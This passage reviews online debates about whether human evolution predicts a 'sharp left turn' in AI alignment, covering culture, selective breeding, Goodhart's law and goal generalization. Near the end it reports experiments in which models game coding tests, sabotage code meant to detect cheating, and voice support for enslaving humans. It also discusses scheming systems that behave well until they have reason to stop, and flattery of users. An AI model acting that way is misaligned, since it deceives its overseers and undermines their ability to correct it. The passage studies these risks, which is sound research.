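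Each side gave some ground. The commenter's concession about inner alignment mattered most for the evolution analogy, because the commenter accepted Pope's reading of ice cream, given his premise that a lifetime is the training. Pope admitted to overclaiming in a related argument. He had written that brains train heavily to predict what they will see, yet nobody wants to sit in a dark room to make the predictions easier. One reader had had this thought, and another recalled the relief of a dark, predictable room after a stroke. Pope added a note accepting that people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings, though he still thought they rarely care much about predicting well for its own sake.

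Pope didn't reply to the commenter's point about outer alignment, and Yudkowsky never gave the answer on evolution that Pope asked for, but this doesn't show that either of them agreed.

In one comment, which seems from its wording to be Pope's, the writer said he had decided to revisit the post and would try to answer all outstanding comments in about two weeks. Another reply, apparently also his, links to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which Pope published on April 11, 2023, so the discussion continued for at least three weeks after the post appeared. It is unclear which of these two comments came first, or when either side last commented.

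## What later arguments and experiments show

Three weeks after his original post, Pope addressed why human ancestors changed slowly for millions of years and then people built cities and rockets in an evolutionary instant. That jump looks like human evolution's most alarming precedent for AI, and those who predict a "sharp left turn" expect AI to make a similar one. Pope thinks culture explains the human jump, and that AI developers already have the equivalent of culture.

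### Culture and the sudden rise of humans

Humans preserve some of what each generation learns by teaching their children. Pope roughly estimates the effect. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

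An update to a brain isn't the same kind of thing as a generation of selection, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. But even if the ratio is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster than selection.

Pope doesn't think AI training has an untapped reserve like this. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large network, not to start millions of small ones and delete them. Researchers have tried two-level training, but with much smaller gaps between the levels. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner-loop computation. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimization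 power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers could learn nothing from the resulting explosions.

Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, either because AIs start doing AI research or because they collect their own training data. But he expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and to allow experiments along the way.

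The post won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which prompted Mowshowitz to write *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He didn't see why an inner process would need a billionfold advantage, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. He also thought Pope's two routes to rapid progress looked a lot like culture, since people also work out how to train one another and create training material. If AIs could do research at a human level, at computer speed and in many copies, he expected vast superintelligence within years at most, which he considered a sharp enough turn.

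Pope replied that speed alone isn't enough for a sharp left turn, because alignment also has to break. He had listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and he didn't expect any of the 88 pairings to interfere catastrophically. If AIs do the same sort of research as people, only faster, he expects the same pattern to continue. This is decent evidence about the next few advances, but weaker evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction that the techniques will fail once systems become much more capable, because none of the eleven advances had produced a system like that.

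Mowshowitz also imagined a world where civilization developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that everyone would count that as good news about AI, so what actually happened must be bad news. He is right about the direction, but what happened can be much weaker evidence than the imagined history would have been. If a general cause would make a sudden jump in development certain, seeing no jump would rule that cause out, but seeing one changes little if a jump was likely anyway. Pope considers the gradual world close to impossible, so what happened barely changes his view.

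Mowshowitz later agreed that there is no reason to cite the jump if it was bound to happen. He thought people cite it because its causes weren't obvious to them beforehand. Pope may also have left out some causes, but he argued that a fuller explanation would have the same implications as long as it still required a large unused reserve.

A more serious objection is that AIs may not yet have had their equivalent of human culture. A person can use a theorem as soon as they hear it, but a model may need to see many examples in training before it can apply the theorem freely. If so, an efficient way for models to share what they learn could cause the jump that Pope thinks has already happened. However, models can already use a theorem that someone puts in the prompt, and developers can give the same notes to every copy, so models already get at least some of the benefit of sharing knowledge.

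### Whether human success counts as alignment

jacob_cannell, who told dxu that evolution had succeeded at aligning human brains, made the full case in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. If the score is the number of copies of human genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of clever species that died out. (jacob_cannell grants that nobody would be around to notice if such failures were too common.)

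In the exchange with dxu, jacob_cannell argued that what matters is how much good an AI does on balance, not whether it is perfectly aligned. One illustration uses two arrows, one for what people want and one for what the AI does. If the AI moves the world a distance L, at an angle θ to the direction people want, the benefit is L cos θ. At 10 degrees, the benefit is about 98% of the ideal, and a stronger AI with the same error does more good.

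That only works if moving sideways does no harm. The sideways distance is L sin θ. At 10 degrees, this is about 0.17 when L is 1 and about 17 when L is 100. People need some things, such as the air temperature, to stay within narrow limits, however much everything else improves. jacob_cannell said the broader point didn't depend on this model, but any version of it needs a reason to think the harm doesn't grow faster than the benefit.

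The LessWrong user TekhneMakre disputed using population size as the score. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which isn't the same as favouring a large population. TekhneMakre gave the example of a gene that helps its carriers but harms the species.

For example, suppose carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers. This advantage makes the gene spread. Suppose also that a non-carrier leaves 1.02 offspring on average when the gene is absent, but only 0.92 when nearly all the others have it. Once every animal carries the gene, each leaves an average of 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 offspring, and the population shrinks by 3.4% a generation.

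jacob_cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that this holds such genes in check. TekhneMakre thought selection within a species did the vast majority of the work. The example shows that a big population isn't simply what selection aims at, but it doesn't remove the fact that creatures with drives only loosely tied to reproduction have reproduced enormously.

The two continued in a published dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* jacob_cannell argued that individual failures to reproduce are normal, since in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre replied that many people would obviously have reproduced more if they had been trying to. Few men are eager to donate sperm, he pointed out, and many people who could raise children avoid having them. This is a good reply, because an animal that tries to breed and fails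 is different from a person who could have children and would rather not.

TekhneMakre did change position on one point, concluding that evolution isn't the kind of process that has a utility function (a measure of how much it prefers each outcome), so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it. TekhneMakre kept a looser version of the analogy, in which a process selects very hard for one thing and produces a mind that pursues another. That version is enough for dxu's purposes without attributing goals to evolution.

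jacob_cannell's concession matters more for AI. The optimistic reading relies on a large population, whose members' differences partly cancel out. If the first AI to pass some threshold took over the world, it would be like one medieval person doing so by magic. jacob_cannell gave a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and agreed that this left a high chance of doom. So human reproductive success is only reassuring to someone who already expects many AIs to share power.

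Using the past to predict the next stage is also a problem because, as a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* observed, evolution's record fits many possible reward functions equally well. One might count physical DNA molecules, while another might count the information in DNA, however people store it. If people upload their minds and abandon biology, the first function would score zero and the second might score very high. Nothing that has happened so far distinguishes the two, which is the same problem as with f and g.

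### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, used the evolution analogy again in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One response is that AI training is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose training data and rewards.

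Dogs are a fairly encouraging example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and strong hormonal responses to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression. AI developers have advantages over breeders. They don't have to wait for a useful mutation, and a language model can represent a complicated idea like human welfare, which a dog's genome presumably can't.

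The comparison to dog breeding corrects a fault in the original analogy, which is that nobody was steering human evolution. But breeding changes genes, and a puppy still has to learn from its own life, so Pope's objection about the two levels applies here too. It is also unclear what a dog would do if it had far more power than its owner. Even the proposal's supporters can imagine superintelligent dogs replacing humanity with more devoted owners, and breeders can't test for that because they only see dogs that depend on people.

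Developers' control over rewards doesn't guarantee that they reward the right thing, either. For example, companies want users to enjoy talking to a chatbot, and training it for that can teach it to flatter users and go along with their delusions. Pope had warned about this kind of failure, where training directly reinforces bad behaviour.

### What replaces imitation

Breeding and evolution both select on results, and AI training has moved in that direction. dxu said that rewarding models for correct reasoning undercut safety arguments based on imitation. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another LessWrong user, disagreed that this was obvious. He said it depended on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's internals, as opposed to making existing abilities more reliable, and that reinforcement learning had been very bad at changing internals in the past. His objection is reasonable, but it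 gets weaker as developers do more of this kind of training.

Pope had described how such training could take a model beyond its examples. A model trained on some data generates many outputs, a checker picks out the better ones, a new model is trained on those, and the cycle repeats. The checker can be another model, a person, or a program that runs the output and scores the result. This process can improve a model greatly in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In most other fields, Pope expects the checker's scores to eventually diverge from real quality, after which the process stops helping.

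Mowshowitz worried that alignment would get worse in this loop, because the new model would inherit the checker's flaws and learn to exploit them. He expected the flaws to grow from round to round. Both views could be right. A chess program can become superhuman without anyone checking its motives, because its developers only want it to win. But a system that learns to satisfy an imperfect judge of helpfulness may get better at satisfying the judge without becoming more helpful.

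In an earlier exchange, dxu and a user called tailcalled discussed how much danger would remain if AIs did keep imitating people. dxu liked the slogan that an AI smart enough to transform the world is smart enough to be dangerous. tailcalled replied that an imitator might kill someone because a person told it to, but that this is a problem for law and policy, as it is when someone tells a human to kill, rather than the kind of extinction risk that worries alignment researchers. tailcalled also thought society could change completely if AIs hired huge numbers of people to do new tasks that the AIs could then copy. dxu's slogan doesn't distinguish an AI with dangerous abilities from one with dangerous aims, and the evolution analogy is only about aims.

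### How trained goals generalize

dxu returned to the question of aims in a discussion of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. One way to model this is to write the measure as U = V + X, where V is what people want and X is an error. dxu disliked this framing because it suggests that V is present in U everywhere, with a bit of noise on top, when a badly specified measure might lose V altogether.

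The earlier food example shows what dxu means. Suppose the designer wants rule g, so that the true value V of a food with richness x is x up to 10 and 20 − x above that, but the system learns rule f, so that U is always x. The error, U − V, is zero for every ancestral food. Above 10 it is x − (20 − x) = 2x − 20, or 20 − 2V. The error grows as the true value falls, so it isn't independent noise. A system that looks for the richest possible food will keep raising U while V drops without limit.

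Thomas Kwa, who defended the framing, agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption. But he argued that if people train U to approximate V, the two match because of real features in the data, not by coincidence. His argument is close to Pope's view that the gap between training and values is orderly. A match of this kind makes an arbitrary goal less likely, but f and g also share a real feature, since in both of them richer food is better up to a point.

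Which rule a system picks may depend on which is simpler, and dxu made a stronger claim about this. In theories of ideal prediction, a hypothesis that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. The length depends on the language used, but switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits. keith_wynroe, another user, objected that a fixed limit still allows huge disagreements. If f takes 50 bits and g takes 60, f is favoured by 1,024 to 1. But if each length can shift by up to 20 bits, another language might give f 65 bits and g 55, which favours g by the same ratio.

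In the comment keith_wynroe was answering, dxu had also claimed that virtually all languages a physical system could use would agree about which goals are natural. keith_wynroe couldn't see the basis for this claim and didn't believe it. Even if it is true, the goal developers want might not be one of the simple ones.

In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an AI on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* thought people were wrong to dismiss this result on the grounds that the AI wasn't clever enough to understand what its reward was for. The experiment shows that a system can stay competent while pursuing the wrong thing, but it doesn't show how often a system that understands its task well would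 do so.

Language models have that understanding, and narrow training can still change them in ways nobody intended. In 2025 researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples contained the same sort of code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

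This result, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, partly supports both sides. dxu can point out that training on one behaviour changed the model far outside the training data. But the change depended on what the behaviour seemed to mean in context, which fits Pope's view that the effect of training depends on what the system was already thinking. The result also supports his advice not to reward bad actions, since the training examples contained the bad behaviour.

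Anthropic researchers found something similar in November 2025, in conditions closer to ordinary AI development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used rewards to train it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also started doing things the training hadn't rewarded. When they asked it in one test to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

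That last finding is the best experimental support for dxu's view here, because the safety training fixed the behaviour in the situations it covered but left problems in others. Still, the researchers found that it helped to prevent the cheating, make the safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. When told this, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. Such a small change in wording probably wouldn't work if trained goals were as hard to influence as the evolution analogy suggests.

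In both experiments, though, the researchers could see the misbehaviour. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's reply, one commenter said that more capable systems had generally been easier to work with, and that techniques developed on weaker systems usually worked better on stronger ones. Another asked whether this would still be true of a system scheming against its developers. It wouldn't, because such a system would give the same good results until it had a reason to stop. dxu made a related point. If alignment happens by default, developers can get away with being careless, but dxu doesn't see how they could find this out without being careless first.
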